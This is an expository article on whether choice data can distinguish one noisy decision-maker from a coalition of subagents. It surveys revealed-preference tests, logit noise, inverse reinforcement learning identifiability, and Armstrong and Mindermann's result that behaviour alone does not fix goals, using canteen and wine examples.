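# Telling a noisy single agent from a coalition of subagents by their choices

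## Two explanations of inconsistent choice

Choices are inconsistent when no single fixed ranking of the options can account for them. For example, suppose a canteen offers one spicy meal and one mild meal every day, and over a long period a diner chooses the spicy meal on six days in ten and the mild meal on the rest. Nothing about the canteen changes, so a diner with one settled taste who never made mistakes would choose the same meal every day.

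The diner may have a single taste, for spicy food, and often make mistakes, or may have two steady tastes at different times, with the taste for spice determining the choice on 60% of days. A household with two cooks, or a firm whose purchases depend on which manager signs the order, can produce the same sort of record.

*Inference of Preference Heterogeneity from Choice Data* (Liang, 2016) asks whether an analyst can tell a chooser who pursues one preference imperfectly from one who deliberately pursues several. Inconsistency that comes from stable goals recurs in a pattern and reflects what the chooser wants, while random error does neither. An analyst who confuses the two will predict badly and may serve the wrong goal. But people also err systematically, as *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) stresses, and a systematic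 error can recur for years without reflecting what the person wants.

### Menus, orderings and noise

A menu is the set of options available in one choice, such as spicy and mild, or spicy, mild and soup when the cook has made soup. A preference ordering ranks all the options from best to worst, such as spicy, then soup, then mild. An agent is anything modeled as having one coherent set of goals, which in the simplest case is one preference ordering.

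An agent that always takes its best available option satisfies choice consistency, which means that whatever it chooses from a menu, it also chooses from any shorter version of that menu that still includes it. If a diner takes the spicy meal when there is soup, he must still take it when the soup runs out, because the best of three options is also the best of any two that include it. *Choice via Dual Ownership* (Bhardwaj and LiCalzi, 2026) uses this property as a test. If someone's choices from two menus violate choice consistency, no single preference can have produced both. Bhardwaj and LiCalzi recall an old example from decision theory, in which a restaurant customer switches from one dish to another on learning that the kitchen also serves frog's legs, which he never orders. He infers from the frog's legs that the restaurant is of a better class, and he ranks the other dishes differently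 there.

The test assumes that nobody makes mistakes. A diner with one taste who picks up the wrong tray on a soup day violates choice consistency, just as the restaurant customer does. Noise is any such departure from an agent's best option that serves none of the agent's goals, and it has at least three sources. The diner's hand may slip, the diner may misjudge how good the mild meal will taste today, or the cashier may record the wrong meal when the diner ate the one they wanted. A slip can happen however much the meals differ in value, while misjudgement mostly changes the choice when their values are close. Writers on measurement often don't distinguish these sources. O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, say they often use "measurement noise" and "decision noise" interchangeably, because they find it natural in economics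 experiments to attribute the noise to the person deciding.

Some experiments can distinguish between the sources of inconsistency. *A Microeconometric Test of Alternative Stochastic Theories of Risky Choice* uses two samples of 46 people, each of whom made 90 choices between two gambles. It compares three models: a "tremble" (a slip with a fixed probability), an error in the perceived difference in value, and a "random preference" model, in which the chooser draws a new preference for each question and follows it exactly. The best-fitting model combined random preferences with a tremble, which suggests that the same person can have varying preferences and also make mistakes. The trembles became rarer as people gained experience. This suggests that the subjects made the slips themselves, since errors in recording their choices would be unlikely to fall as they learned.

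Not every changed answer is an error. In an experiment described in *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2022), participants were asked the same question several times in a row and knew it was the same question, yet 71% of them gave different answers. Someone who knowingly changes their answer may want to hedge or may like variety, in which case the variation serves a goal and is not noise.

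The most common mathematical model of noise is logit choice, also called Boltzmann choice. Write *u*(*x*) for the utility of option *x*, a number that measures how much the agent values it. The probability that the agent takes *x* from menu *A* is then

$$P(x \mid A) = \frac{e^{u(x)/\sigma}}{\sum_{y \in A} e^{u(y)/\sigma}}$$

where *σ* sets the amount of noise. As *σ* shrinks towards zero the agent almost always takes the best option, and as *σ* grows very large it picks at random with equal odds. In an example of Liang's, with three dishes one unit of utility apart and *σ* equal to one half, the agent takes the best dish with probability 0.86, the next with 0.12 and the worst with 0.02. The canteen record needs a much weaker preference. With *σ* equal to 1, a diner whose utility for the spicy meal exceeds that for the mild meal by about 0.41 will take the spicy meal six times in ten.

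### Coalitions and their rules

The rival explanation is that the choices come from a coalition, which consists of a set of subagents, each with its own goals, and a rule for deciding what to do. In the canteen example, one subagent loves spicy food, the other loves mild food, and the rule puts the first in charge on 60% of days. With the same two subagents but a different rule, the diner may eat quite differently.

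Under rotating control, one subagent makes each choice alone, but which subagent decides varies. Bhardwaj and LiCalzi describe this with an "ownership rule", which assigns each menu to one preference. The choice is then the option on the menu that ranks highest in that preference. A parent might let a child choose from small menus and keep the large ones for herself. Two experts who disagree might give the decision to the one whose favourite is higher in the other's ranking. Control can also be assigned at random, as in the canteen.

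In a joint decision, several subagents shape the same choice through weighting, voting, bargaining or veto. In *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models*, Ambrus and Rozen (2012) model such choices as the result of combining several utility functions in a way that can depend on the menu.

Suppose the cook adds a medium-hot dish. The lover of spicy food values the spicy, medium and mild meals at 4, 3 and 0, and the lover of mild food values them at 0, 2 and 3. If the two take turns choosing, the diner never eats the medium dish, because it is nobody's favourite. If they add up their values, the totals are 4, 5 and 3, and the diner eats the medium dish every day. These totals give a single preference ordering, so the diner's choices are consistent on every menu, and an analyst who looks only for inconsistency will count one agent. Repeated choices from an unchanged menu can reveal that subagents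 are taking turns, but not that they are deciding jointly with fixed weights. To detect a joint decision, an analyst needs something that shifts the weights, or separate information about the subagents.

Joint decisions can also mislead in the opposite direction. Bhardwaj and LiCalzi construct a case with five options, here represented as dishes. A health-minded subagent rules out the curry whenever there is salad, and both the curry and the stew whenever there is fruit. A second subagent then chooses from what remains, ranking curry first, followed by stew, soup, fruit and salad. From curry, stew and soup, the diner takes the curry. When the cook adds salad, the diner takes the stew, and when the cook adds fruit as well, the diner takes the soup. All three chosen dishes were on the smallest menu, so every pair of choices violates choice consistency. An analyst who assumed rotating control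 would have to posit three subagents, although only two were involved.

A single model can also combine noise and subagents. *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) includes a chooser with two selves. One always takes its favourite option, and the other picks each option with a probability proportional to a fixed weight. Logit choice has the same form, with weights derived from utilities. Here the randomising self prefers a mixture to any single option, so the formula describes its preference, although it represents error in other models.

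### What more data can and cannot settle

An analyst would learn little from ten days in the canteen, but this is the ordinary problem of too little data, and more observation solves it. If the true rate of spicy meals is 60%, the share in a sample of ten independent days has a standard error of about 15 percentage points. Over ten thousand days, the standard error falls to half a point.

Recording more of the diner's meals does not help to choose between the two explanations. A single agent with logit noise and a utility gap of 0.41 would choose spicy meals 60% of the time, and so would a pair of error-free subagents who draw lots each morning with odds of six to four. The two models are observationally equivalent for this kind of data, meaning that they make the same predictions about the tally however long it grows. A feature of a model is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind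 would determine it uniquely under the stated assumptions. The number of subagents is therefore not identifiable from the diner's tally.

Repeated answers from each member of a group can change that. Suppose many diners at a canteen each report one meal, and 60% report the spicy one. Each diner may choose spicy food 60% of the time, or 60% of the diners may always choose it while the rest always choose mild. One report from each diner cannot separate these possibilities, even with a million diners. With two reports each, diners with fixed preferences would always match their own first answer, while diners who choose independently each time would match it only 52% of the time. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves a general version of this result for annotators, the people who label data by judging it. If each annotator's answers are independent of one another once the annotator's type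 is fixed, the covariance between two answers from the same annotator, which measures how far they move together, equals the persistent part of the disagreement between annotators.

Repeating the choice shows how the crowd divides, but not what produces any one diner's choices. A diner with two tastes, one of which is picked at random each morning, will also make matching choices only 52% of the time, exactly like a diner with one taste who wavers.

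Research on risky choices illustrates the benefit of richer records. People seem more cautious when they choose between two gambles than when they put a price on each, and many researchers have concluded that people have no stable preferences. O'Donoghue and colleagues worked out which combinations of choices and prices a population with stable but noisy preferences could produce. They then examined 424 experiments in which the same subjects both chose between gambles and priced them. Using only the overall share of cautious answers under each method, and their strictest assumptions about noise, they rejected stable preferences in 12% of the experiments. When they linked each subject's choices to that subject's prices in the same data, they rejected stable preferences in roughly 80% of the 84 groups into which they sorted it. The linked analysis also assumed that tastes and noise are independent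 and follow bell-shaped distributions, and the researchers caution that a rejection may reflect a wrong assumption of this kind rather than unstable preferences.

Any claim of identifiability therefore depends heavily on its stated assumptions. *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* proves that, if a chooser fits the two-system model, its choice probabilities determine every part of the model: each system's share, the ordering that one system follows, and the weights that the other uses. The theorem does not show that the chooser has two systems.

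### The usual assumption in inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, from observed behaviour. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey these methods alongside their older counterpart in economics. The largest application they know of inferred route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips. The methods usually assume a single agent with logit noise, whose utilities include the long-run consequences of each action. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) notes that standard methods treat all demonstrations as the product of one observation model. Given the canteen record, such a method would infer one agent with a slight liking for spicy food. If the diner in fact had two strong tastes, the method would have treated the second as noise.

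The randomness in the formula can be interpreted in two ways. Economists, as Rawat and Rust explain, usually assume that the chooser always takes the best option, but that the analyst cannot observe everything that makes it best, such as a passing mood. This is a random utility model, in which each choice maximises a utility function drawn at random from a fixed distribution. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which assigns probabilities to candidate reward functions, treats the randomness as failure to optimise. Both interpretations give the logit formula for a single choice without later consequences, so a good fit cannot show whether the chooser made a mistake.

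The methods have an identification problem even when one agent is in charge. Choice probabilities reveal only differences in value between actions, and many reward functions produce the same differences. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that observing the agent in two sufficiently different environments can determine the reward function up to a constant, but this assumes that the analyst knows how the agent turns rewards into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann drop that assumption and show that knowing exactly what a person would do in every situation is still not enough to tell the person's goals from their errors.

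### From single choices to ordered records

The simplest choice record lists one choice from each of several menus. It can reveal violations of choice consistency, but not how often they would recur. A fuller record gives the share of occasions on which the chooser took each option from each menu. Researchers can also ask the same chooser the same question again and compare the answers, or record all the choices in order. In the canteen, an ordered record would show whether the mild days come in runs or at random, which a tally of six in ten can't show.

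## Why behaviour alone cannot fix the number of agents

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a complete record of choices does not reveal a person's goals, and a small extension of their proof covers the number of subagents. To infer either one, the analyst has to assume something about how goals turn into behaviour. Assuming logit noise rules out many possible explanations, but one noisy agent can still have exactly the same choice frequencies as a rotating coalition if the analyst observes them in only one environment.

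### Policies, rewards and planners

Armstrong and Mindermann describe behaviour by a policy π, which assigns an action to every situation the person could face. The scores in a reward function *R* lie between −1 and 1. A planner *p* turns a reward function into a policy, and it includes all the person's skill, biases and errors. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the person's policy when

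$$p(R) = \pi$$

The analyst in this framework already knows the whole policy and the consequences of every action, and so can predict everything the person will do. More observation would add nothing. The analyst must still split the policy into a planner and a reward function.

A diner chooses the mild meal over the spicy one on ordinary days, but chooses the spicy meal when there is also soup. These choices violate choice consistency. He may prefer mild food but get confused by longer menus, or prefer spicy food but overlook it unless the soup draws him to that counter. He may also be making no mistake, because a reward function can depend on the situation, and he may want spicy food only when there is soup. Each explanation is a different pair (*p*, *R*), but all of them produce the same choices.

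Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function *R*, there is a planner *p* with *p*(*R*) = π. The proof uses the planner that returns π for every reward function. Behaviour therefore rules out no reward function, and it rules out few planners, because any planner that returns π for some reward function remains possible.

Some ambiguity about rewards is harmless. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change how the person ranks outcomes. Other ambiguity disappears once the analyst has seen a rational agent in enough environments. An unknown planner is a harder problem, because a planner that ignores the reward it is given can reproduce the person's behaviour in every environment.

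The ambiguity matters to anyone who has to act on the person's behalf. Let an assistant follow some policy ρ, and write $V_R^{\rho}$ for the total reward it can expect under *R*, and $V_R^{*}$ for the most that any policy could expect. The difference is the assistant's regret:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\rho, R) = V_R^{*} - V_R^{\rho}$$

Whatever policy ρ the assistant follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half the worst regret that any policy could have under any reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann take this bound from work by Everitt and colleagues on agents that see a corrupted version of their reward. The bound holds because if *R* is a possible reward function, so is −*R*, and whatever ρ gains under one it loses under the other. Its two regrets therefore add up to the gap between the best and worst policies for *R*, so at least one of them must be half that gap or more.

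Suppose the spicy meal in the canteen is worth 1 and the mild meal −1, or the other way round. Compared with always ordering the better meal, an assistant who always orders the spicy one loses nothing in the first case and 2 a day in the second. An assistant who alternates loses an average of 1 a day in either case, and no policy can guarantee a smaller loss.

### Three degenerate pairs

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations does not rule out a planner that ignores its input, even though such a planner is an odd model of a person. They give three "degenerate" planner-reward pairs that fit any policy and are very simple to construct.

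The indifferent planner $p_\pi$ returns π for every reward function, and its partner is the reward function that is zero everywhere. The greedy planner $p_g$ takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward. Its partner is the reward function

$$R_\pi(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \pi(s) = a \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

which gives 1 for doing what the person does in situation *s* and 0 for anything else. The anti-greedy planner $-p_g$ takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and its partner is $-R_\pi$. The two negations cancel, because the action with the lowest score under $-R_\pi$ is the one with the highest score under $R_\pi$.

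| Pair | What the diner wants | How he chooses | His mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(p_\pi, 0)$ | Nothing | By a fixed routine | None |
| $(p_g, R_\pi)$ | To eat exactly what he eats | He takes the best meal | None |
| $(-p_g, -R_\pi)$ | To eat anything else | He takes the worst meal | Every meal |

### Why simplicity does not exclude them

Armstrong and Mindermann measure how complex a pair is by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. A simplicity prior gives more probability to pairs with shorter programs, which is one way to make Occam's razor precise.

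Running the planner of any compatible pair on its reward function produces the policy, so the policy is at most slightly more complex than the simplest compatible pair. Building a degenerate pair from the policy also takes very little code. For $(p_\pi, 0)$, the program wraps the policy in a planner that ignores its input and adds a zero reward function. For $(p_g, R_\pi)$, the reward function compares each action with the one the policy would take. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest compatible pair.

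Negating both the preferences and the planner adds just as little to the length of the program. If a liking for mild food and a distractible planner fit the diner's meals, so do a dislike of mild food and a planner that works against his wishes. A common simplicity prior halves the probability of a pair for every extra bit of program, so a difference of a few bits would somewhat favour the shorter pair. But the argument doesn't establish which pair is shorter.

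The complexity of a planner and reward function depends on the programming language used to describe them. A language could be designed so that the single symbol 0 stands for the correct pair and every other pair needs an enormous program. Changing the language alters all complexities by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore begin with two claims that they call semi-formal, because both refer to a "reasonable" language. The first is that degenerate pairs are among the simplest that fit a human policy, and the second is that every compatible pair has a counterpart of similar complexity with the opposite reward function. They then prove both claims for any language in which the conversions between pairs add at most *c* to the length of the program, but they leave it to intuition how small *c* should be.

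They also conjecture that a pair people would accept as reasonable is much more complex than the degenerate ones. Their main evidence is the amount of detail such a pair would have to contain. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable planner would have to specify the size of every such bias. People also disagree about what counts as a bias, and the same person may judge differently at another time.

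This evidence does not quite establish the conjecture. Human behaviour is very complex, and the shortest program for it might work by running a reasonable planner on a reasonable reward function. The reasonable pair would then be the simplest, and the degenerate pairs would be slightly longer. However, a reasonable pair determines which actions are mistakes as well as which actions the person takes, and nobody has found a simple way to compute the mistakes from the actions. This supports the conjecture but does not prove it. Even without the conjecture, the result about negation is enough to show that simplicity cannot reliably identify what someone wants.

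Physicists rely on simplicity with great success, even though they could fit the whole history of the universe with empty initial conditions and a law that lists every event. Their success is compatible with the argument here, because they mostly use simplicity to predict what will happen, and it works for predicting people too. The trouble starts when an analyst has to decide which part of a successful prediction counts as the person's goal.

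Other measures of simplicity do not remove the problem. If the measure includes running time, $(p_\pi, 0)$ still does well, because its planner never evaluates the reward function. The other two degenerate pairs do well if the planner may read the program that computes the reward. Penalising complex reward functions alone favours the zero reward, and penalising complex planners alone favours the greedy planner. Requiring the two parts to be equally complex does not help either, because an analyst can treat the person as indifferent in some situations and greedy in the rest, and adjust the split until the complexities match.

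### From one reward function to several

Armstrong and Mindermann consider only one reward function. Their argument extends to coalitions, although they do not take this step themselves. Replace the planner by an aggregation rule *g*, which takes *n* reward functions, one for each subagent, and returns a policy. A coalition fits the person's behaviour when

$$g(R_1, \ldots, R_n) = \pi$$

Now let *g* be the constant rule that returns π whatever the subagents want. The equation then holds for every *n* and every set of reward functions, so behaviour alone determines neither the number of agents nor their reward functions. The diner's meals are compatible with one agent, two or two hundred, each of which may want anything.

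Requiring every subagent to have some influence does not help. Suppose one subagent gets a reward of 1 only for the spicy meal on soup days, and another gets 1 only for the mild meal on ordinary days. A rule that takes the action with the highest total reward then reproduces the diner's meals exactly, and he would eat differently if either subagent wanted something else. We can get any other number of subagents, *n*, by giving each an equal share of $R_\pi$. The total is $R_\pi$ again, and a large enough change in one subagent's rewards would still change the choice.

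A simplicity prior does little to narrow down *n*. With the constant rule and zero rewards, the program only has to encode the number of subagents, which takes about ten extra bits for a thousand subagents. A single agent will always be among the simplest explanations, even when the chooser is a coalition, so its simplicity is no evidence against a coalition. A modeller has to restrict *g* to limit *n*, as Ambrus and Rozen do when they relate the number of selves to the number of inconsistencies.

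The policies in this framework are deterministic, so the same situation always leads to the same action. Armstrong and Mindermann note that the framework can imitate randomness with pseudo-random policies, which follow a fixed rule but look random. In the canteen example, the situation could include the date, and the policy could assign a meal to each date, with the spicy meal on six dates in ten. Such policies are enough for the impossibility results, but choice frequencies are easier to study in a model with probabilities.

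### One noisy agent in place of a coalition

If we assume the planner is logit choice, only the reward function is unknown. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out how much the reward function can still vary without changing the behaviour.

Their agent moves between states, and each action can affect which state comes next. The value of taking action *a* in state *s* is

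$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s')$$

Here *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) is the probability that the action leads to state *s*′, and *V*(*s*′) is the value of being there. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much the future counts. The agent takes action *a* with probability

$$\pi(a \mid s) = e^{(Q(s,a) - V(s))/\sigma}, \qquad V(s) = \sigma \log \sum_{a} e^{Q(s,a)/\sigma}$$

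This is the logit formula with *Q* in place of utility. Cao and colleagues derive it by assuming an agent that values variety in its own actions, but an agent that makes logit errors would choose with the same probabilities.

Now take any policy that gives every action a positive probability in every state, and choose any number *v*(*s*) for each state. Cao and colleagues prove that exactly one reward function produces this policy with *V* = *v*:

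$$R(s,a) = \sigma \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

We can check the formula by substituting it into the equation for *Q* and assuming that *V* = *v*. The terms for the future cancel, leaving *Q*(*s*, *a*) = σ log π(*a* | *s*) + *v*(*s*). Because the probabilities in each state add up to 1, the equation for *V* then gives *V*(*s*) = *v*(*s*), as assumed, and the choice probabilities are π. The full proof also shows that no other *V* is possible.

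The simplest option is to set every *v*(*s*) to zero, so that each reward is σ times the logarithm of the action's probability. Rawat and Rust describe this as a trivial estimator that fits any observed behaviour perfectly. With σ equal to 1, the spicy meal in the canteen record has a reward of log 0.6, or −0.51, and the mild meal has a reward of log 0.4, or −0.92. The difference is 0.41, the same utility gap that fits the diner's tally.

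A rotating coalition has choice probabilities too. If subagent *i* is in charge in state *s* with probability $w_i(s)$ and then follows its own policy $\pi_i$, the coalition's policy is

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \sum_i w_i(s)\, \pi_i(a \mid s)$$

Suppose that on soup days three error-free subagents take turns choosing the food. The spicy-food lover is in control on 50% of these days, the mild-food lover on 30%, and the soup lover on 20%. A single logit agent with rewards of about −0.69, −1.20 and −1.61 for the three options chooses them in the same proportions. The theorem guarantees that some logit agent exactly matches any rotating coalition that sometimes takes each action in each state. If the coalition never takes some action, no logit agent matches it exactly, but one with a low enough reward for that action comes arbitrarily close.

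Even a single logit agent's policy is compatible with many different rewards. With five states and three actions, there are fifteen rewards to find. The policy supplies only ten independent probabilities, because the three in each state must add up to 1, so five numbers remain free, one for each state. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the same count. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces the result to economics work by Magnac and Thesmar in 2002, and expresses the freedom as a "potential" attached to each state. The potential is like a bonus that the agent gains on entering a state and loses on leaving it. The gain and loss cancel, so the agent has no reason to act differently.

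### What changing the environment adds

Rewards that fit the observed choices equally well in one environment can predict different choices in another. One diner may pick the spicy meal for its taste, and another because its queue is short and leaves time for coffee. Their choices look the same until the queues change. Economists often get a unique answer by assuming they know the reward of one action in every state. Rawat and Rust warn that if this assumption is wrong, the model still fits the observed choices perfectly but may mispredict choices when circumstances change.

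Cao and colleagues prove in their second theorem that two sufficiently different environments can determine the reward function up to a constant. The environments may differ in the consequences of actions or in the discount factor. Alternatively, there may be no single reward function that fits both sets of choices. With five states and three actions, the two environments together supply twenty independent probabilities for fifteen rewards, so a single logit agent can now fail to fit. If the two environments are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated probabilities can lead to large errors in the rewards.

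A coalition can fail this test. Suppose the canteen starts giving away a dessert with one of the two meals. The log odds of the spicy meal are the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of the mild meal, and they start at 0.41. For a logit agent with σ equal to 1, a dessert worth *d* raises them by *d* if it comes with the spicy meal and lowers them by *d* if it comes with the mild meal. If *d* is 1, the share of spicy meals rises from 60% to 80% in the first case and falls to 36% in the second.

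Now suppose three error-free subagents take turns choosing. One always takes the spicy meal and chooses on 60% of days. Another prefers the mild meal but will switch for a dessert, and chooses on 30%. The third always takes the mild meal and chooses on the remaining 10%. The share of spicy meals stays at 60% when the dessert comes with the mild meal, but rises to 90% when it comes with the spicy meal. A logit agent would have to place no value on dessert to match the first result and value it at about 1.8 to match the second, so no single logit agent with fixed tastes can match both.

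A coalition that adds up its subagents' rewards with fixed weights and chooses with logit noise behaves like a single agent, so it passes this test in every environment.

Failing the test does not prove there are several agents, either. The test assumes one reward function, logit noise of constant size, and a correct account of what each action leads to. Any of these assumptions may be wrong. A single diner who notices the dessert only when it is next to the spicy meal would produce the same figures as the three subagents.

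Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, studies this kind of failure for choices between two options. In Xing's model, the log odds of a choice equal the difference in reward, multiplied by the attention the person pays to that comparison, plus a default tendency to pick one of the options. Suppose the spicy, medium and mild meals are worth 2, 1 and 0. With full attention everywhere and no defaults, the log odds are 1 for spicy over medium, 1 for medium over mild, and −2 for mild over spicy, which add up to zero around the circle. Xing proves that a single reward function with logit noise can fit a set of comparisons only if the log odds add up to zero around every such circle. If the diner pays half as much attention when comparing mild with spicy, the log odds for that comparison become −1 and the total becomes 1. No single reward function with logit noise can then fit the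 choices, even though one agent with one set of tastes made them.

Xing tested this on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. The votes had a circular component larger than sampling noise could explain, so no single reward function with logit noise fits them. Uneven attention or a mixture of voters with different tastes could produce this pattern. Xing also proves that comparison frequencies alone cannot in general separate reward, attention and defaults, however many comparisons there are.

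### Real planners are not arbitrary

Knowledge of how people choose and err would narrow the possibilities, but it has to come from somewhere other than the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann make this point in response to the objection that people do not work the way these constructions suppose, since nobody chooses lunch by pursuing the opposite of what they want and psychologists know a good deal about how people err. Armstrong and Mindermann call the extra premises "normative assumptions" because they concern what counts as a reasonable goal or a mistake. They infer that people share such assumptions from the fact that people often agree about one another's goals and mistakes.

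Asking the diner what he wants still requires assumptions. His answer is another action, and the policy already includes what he would say to any question. To treat the answer as evidence about his goals, the analyst has to assume that the diner knows what he wants and reports it honestly.

An analyst who assumes an approximately correct planner is in a much better position than one who assumes nothing. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider it practically impossible to build a fully accurate model of how human preferences lead to behaviour. They therefore ask how wrong a model can be before it leads to faulty conclusions about the reward function, and derive exact conditions for several standard planners. They also cite experiments in which inaccurate planners led to large errors in the inferred rewards and more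 accurate ones led to smaller errors.

How much an analyst can learn depends on the planner. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) examines an agent that is still learning to act well. If the analyst assumes only that the agent has "no regret", meaning that its average loss compared with the best policy shrinks towards zero, its behaviour in general reveals only which action it prefers in each state. If the analyst assumes logit choice, they can bound the error in the inferred rewards using how often the agent visited each state. Logit errors are informative because the agent makes mistakes that lose a lot of reward less often than mistakes that lose little. But the paper points out that perfect logit choice is a poor model of limited human reasoning, since the agent would have to know the value of every action exactly.

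### Looking inside the chooser

An analyst who can see how the chooser works has evidence that behaviour alone does not provide. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and has a strong hand. Bob can beat it only with one unlikely pair of cards, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls his bet. She may want money and judge from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win and judge from his confidence that he will. These goals are exact opposites, yet both lead her to call. If Alice were a computer program, an analyst could see whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether it calls when those chances are high or when they are low.

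A program's code could help to count the agents in it. One program might contain two reward functions and a random switch between them, and another might contain one reward function and logit noise. Their choice frequencies could be identical, but a reader of the code could tell them apart. The reader would still have to assume that a variable named something like "chance of winning" represents the chance of winning.

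A follow-up post, *normative assumptions need not be complex*, describes a short procedure for reading goals from code. It searches an agent's program for a part that assigns a number to each history of events, and for another part that uses those numbers to choose actions. If it can verify that the agent chooses this way, it returns the first part as the agent's reward function. No procedure can verify this for every program, but a short one can succeed on many programs far more complex than itself. Applied to a human brain, the procedure would find no such parts and return a trivial reward, so a version for people would need many more assumptions about how human minds work.

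## Counting preferences and counting errors in a set of choices

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that choices alone are compatible with any goals, but an analyst who restricts how goals turn into choices can begin to count subagents. One simple restriction is to assume that each choice is either an error or the best option on its menu under one of a few fixed preference orderings. This describes a coalition whose subagents take turns controlling the choices and occasionally make mistakes. The analyst needs only a list of menus and the choice made from each. The analyst then counts orderings and errors, and can reduce either count by accepting more of the other.

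### One ordering, with the rest as error

Houtman and Maks (1985), in *Determining All Maximal Data Subsets Consistent with Revealed Preference*, assume a single ordering and look for the largest part of the record that fits it. Suppose the canteen's diner chose mild over spicy, spicy over soup, and mild over soup, but chose spicy when all three were available. The last choice conflicts with the first, and deleting either one leaves three choices that fit a single ordering. Deleting the last implies that he likes mild food best and made a mistake when he faced the full menu, while deleting the first implies that he likes spicy food best and made a mistake when he chose between mild and spicy. Houtman and Maks's algorithm therefore lists every smallest set of deletions.

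The algorithm is designed for shopping records, which give the prices in each period and the quantities the shopper bought. If she bought one basket when another cost no more, we infer that she preferred the one she bought and draw an arrow from it to the other. A loop of arrows means that no preference ordering fits all her choices, so the algorithm looks for the smallest sets of baskets whose removal breaks every loop.

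Houtman and Maks cite Koo's earlier study of food purchases by 250 households, in which nearly every family made relatively few inconsistent choices. National consumption totals for the Netherlands, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States showed hardly any inconsistencies, even though each total combines many people's choices. Such totals can easily be consistent when real spending grows every year, because consumers could rarely have afforded the later baskets in earlier years, so few pairs of years can conflict. A consistent record is therefore weak evidence for a single agent unless the menus left room for several agents to disagree.

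### No errors, and as many orderings as necessary

Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, start with a choice function, which assigns one choice to every possible menu. They allow no errors and look for the smallest number of orderings such that every choice is the best option on its menu under at least one ordering. In the frog's legs example, two orderings are enough, one for menus with frog's legs and one for menus without.

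If there are *N* options, an analyst can explain any set of choices with *N* orderings that each put a different option first. Kalai and colleagues prove that *N* − 1 orderings always suffice. Let *b* be an option that the chooser does not take from the full menu. For every other option *a*, the analyst writes down an ordering with *a* first and *b* second. Whenever the chooser takes *a*, the ordering headed by *a* explains the choice. Whenever the chooser takes *b*, at least one option must be missing from the menu, because the chooser does not take *b* from the full menu. The ordering headed by a missing option has *b* in second place, so it ranks *b* highest among the options that remain.

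In a canteen that serves a spicy meal, a mild meal and soup, two orderings can therefore explain any choice function. If the diner takes the spicy meal from the full menu, the orderings spicy > mild > soup and soup > mild > spicy explain his choices, regardless of what he takes from the smaller menus. An analyst therefore learns nothing about him by finding that two subagents could account for his choices.

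Kalai and colleagues prove that the share of choice functions that need fewer than *N* − 1 orderings tends to zero as *N* grows. If *N* − 2 orderings were enough, at least two options, *a* and *b*, would not come first in any of them. The chooser could then never take *a* from a menu that contains *a*, *b* and the first option of every ordering that ranks *a* above *b*, because those orderings rank their own first option above *a* and the others rank *b* above *a*. We can label the two options so that there are at least 2<sup>(*N*−2)/2</sup> such menus, and a choice function drawn at random is very unlikely to avoid *a* on all of them. With 20 options there are at least 512 of these menus, and the bound in the proof implies that fewer than two choice functions in a thousand need fewer than 19 orderings.

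People do not pick their habits at random, so a count far below *N* − 1 suggests that the choices have some structure. But that structure may be unrelated to having several preferences.

### One taste that looks like many

Kalai and colleagues take from McFadden the example of a diner who always orders the second-cheapest wine on the list. He orders the wines by price, follows one rule and makes no mistakes. If there are four wines, A, B, C and D, from cheapest to most expensive, he takes B when A, B and C are available, but C when A runs out, which violates choice consistency. Two preference orderings explain all his choices. The ordering B, A, D, C covers every menu that includes both A and B, and the choice of D over C. The ordering C, D, A, B covers the remaining menus.

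The same construction works for longer lists. Suppose the wines are split into a cheaper half and a more expensive half. If a menu has at least two wines from the cheaper half, he takes one of them, and if it has none, he chooses from the more expensive half. Orderings that work for a list half as long can cover both cases if they rank the cheaper half on top. If a menu has exactly one wine from the cheaper half, he takes the cheapest of the others, and one extra ordering explains every such choice. Doubling the list therefore adds one ordering, and *N* wines need at most log<sub>2</sub> *N*, rounded up. Kalai and colleagues prove that fewer are not enough. With *n* orderings, each wine has to rank above the most expensive one in a different combination of orderings, and never in all of them, so there can be at most 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 wines besides the most expensive. For a list of 1,000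 wines, the count is ten orderings, although the diner has only one.

Houtman and Maks's method does no better here. Four wines make eleven menus of two or more, and no single ordering fits more than seven of his choices, so the method would count the other four as errors.

A voter who always picks the median candidate on a left–right scale is a more extreme case. With many candidates, explaining his choices takes nearly as many orderings as there are candidates. Kalai and colleagues suggest that two opposed aims, which he balances in every choice, may explain his choices better. Their count assumes rotating control, so it can overstate the number of subagents who decide jointly, as in Bhardwaj and LiCalzi's case with five dishes.

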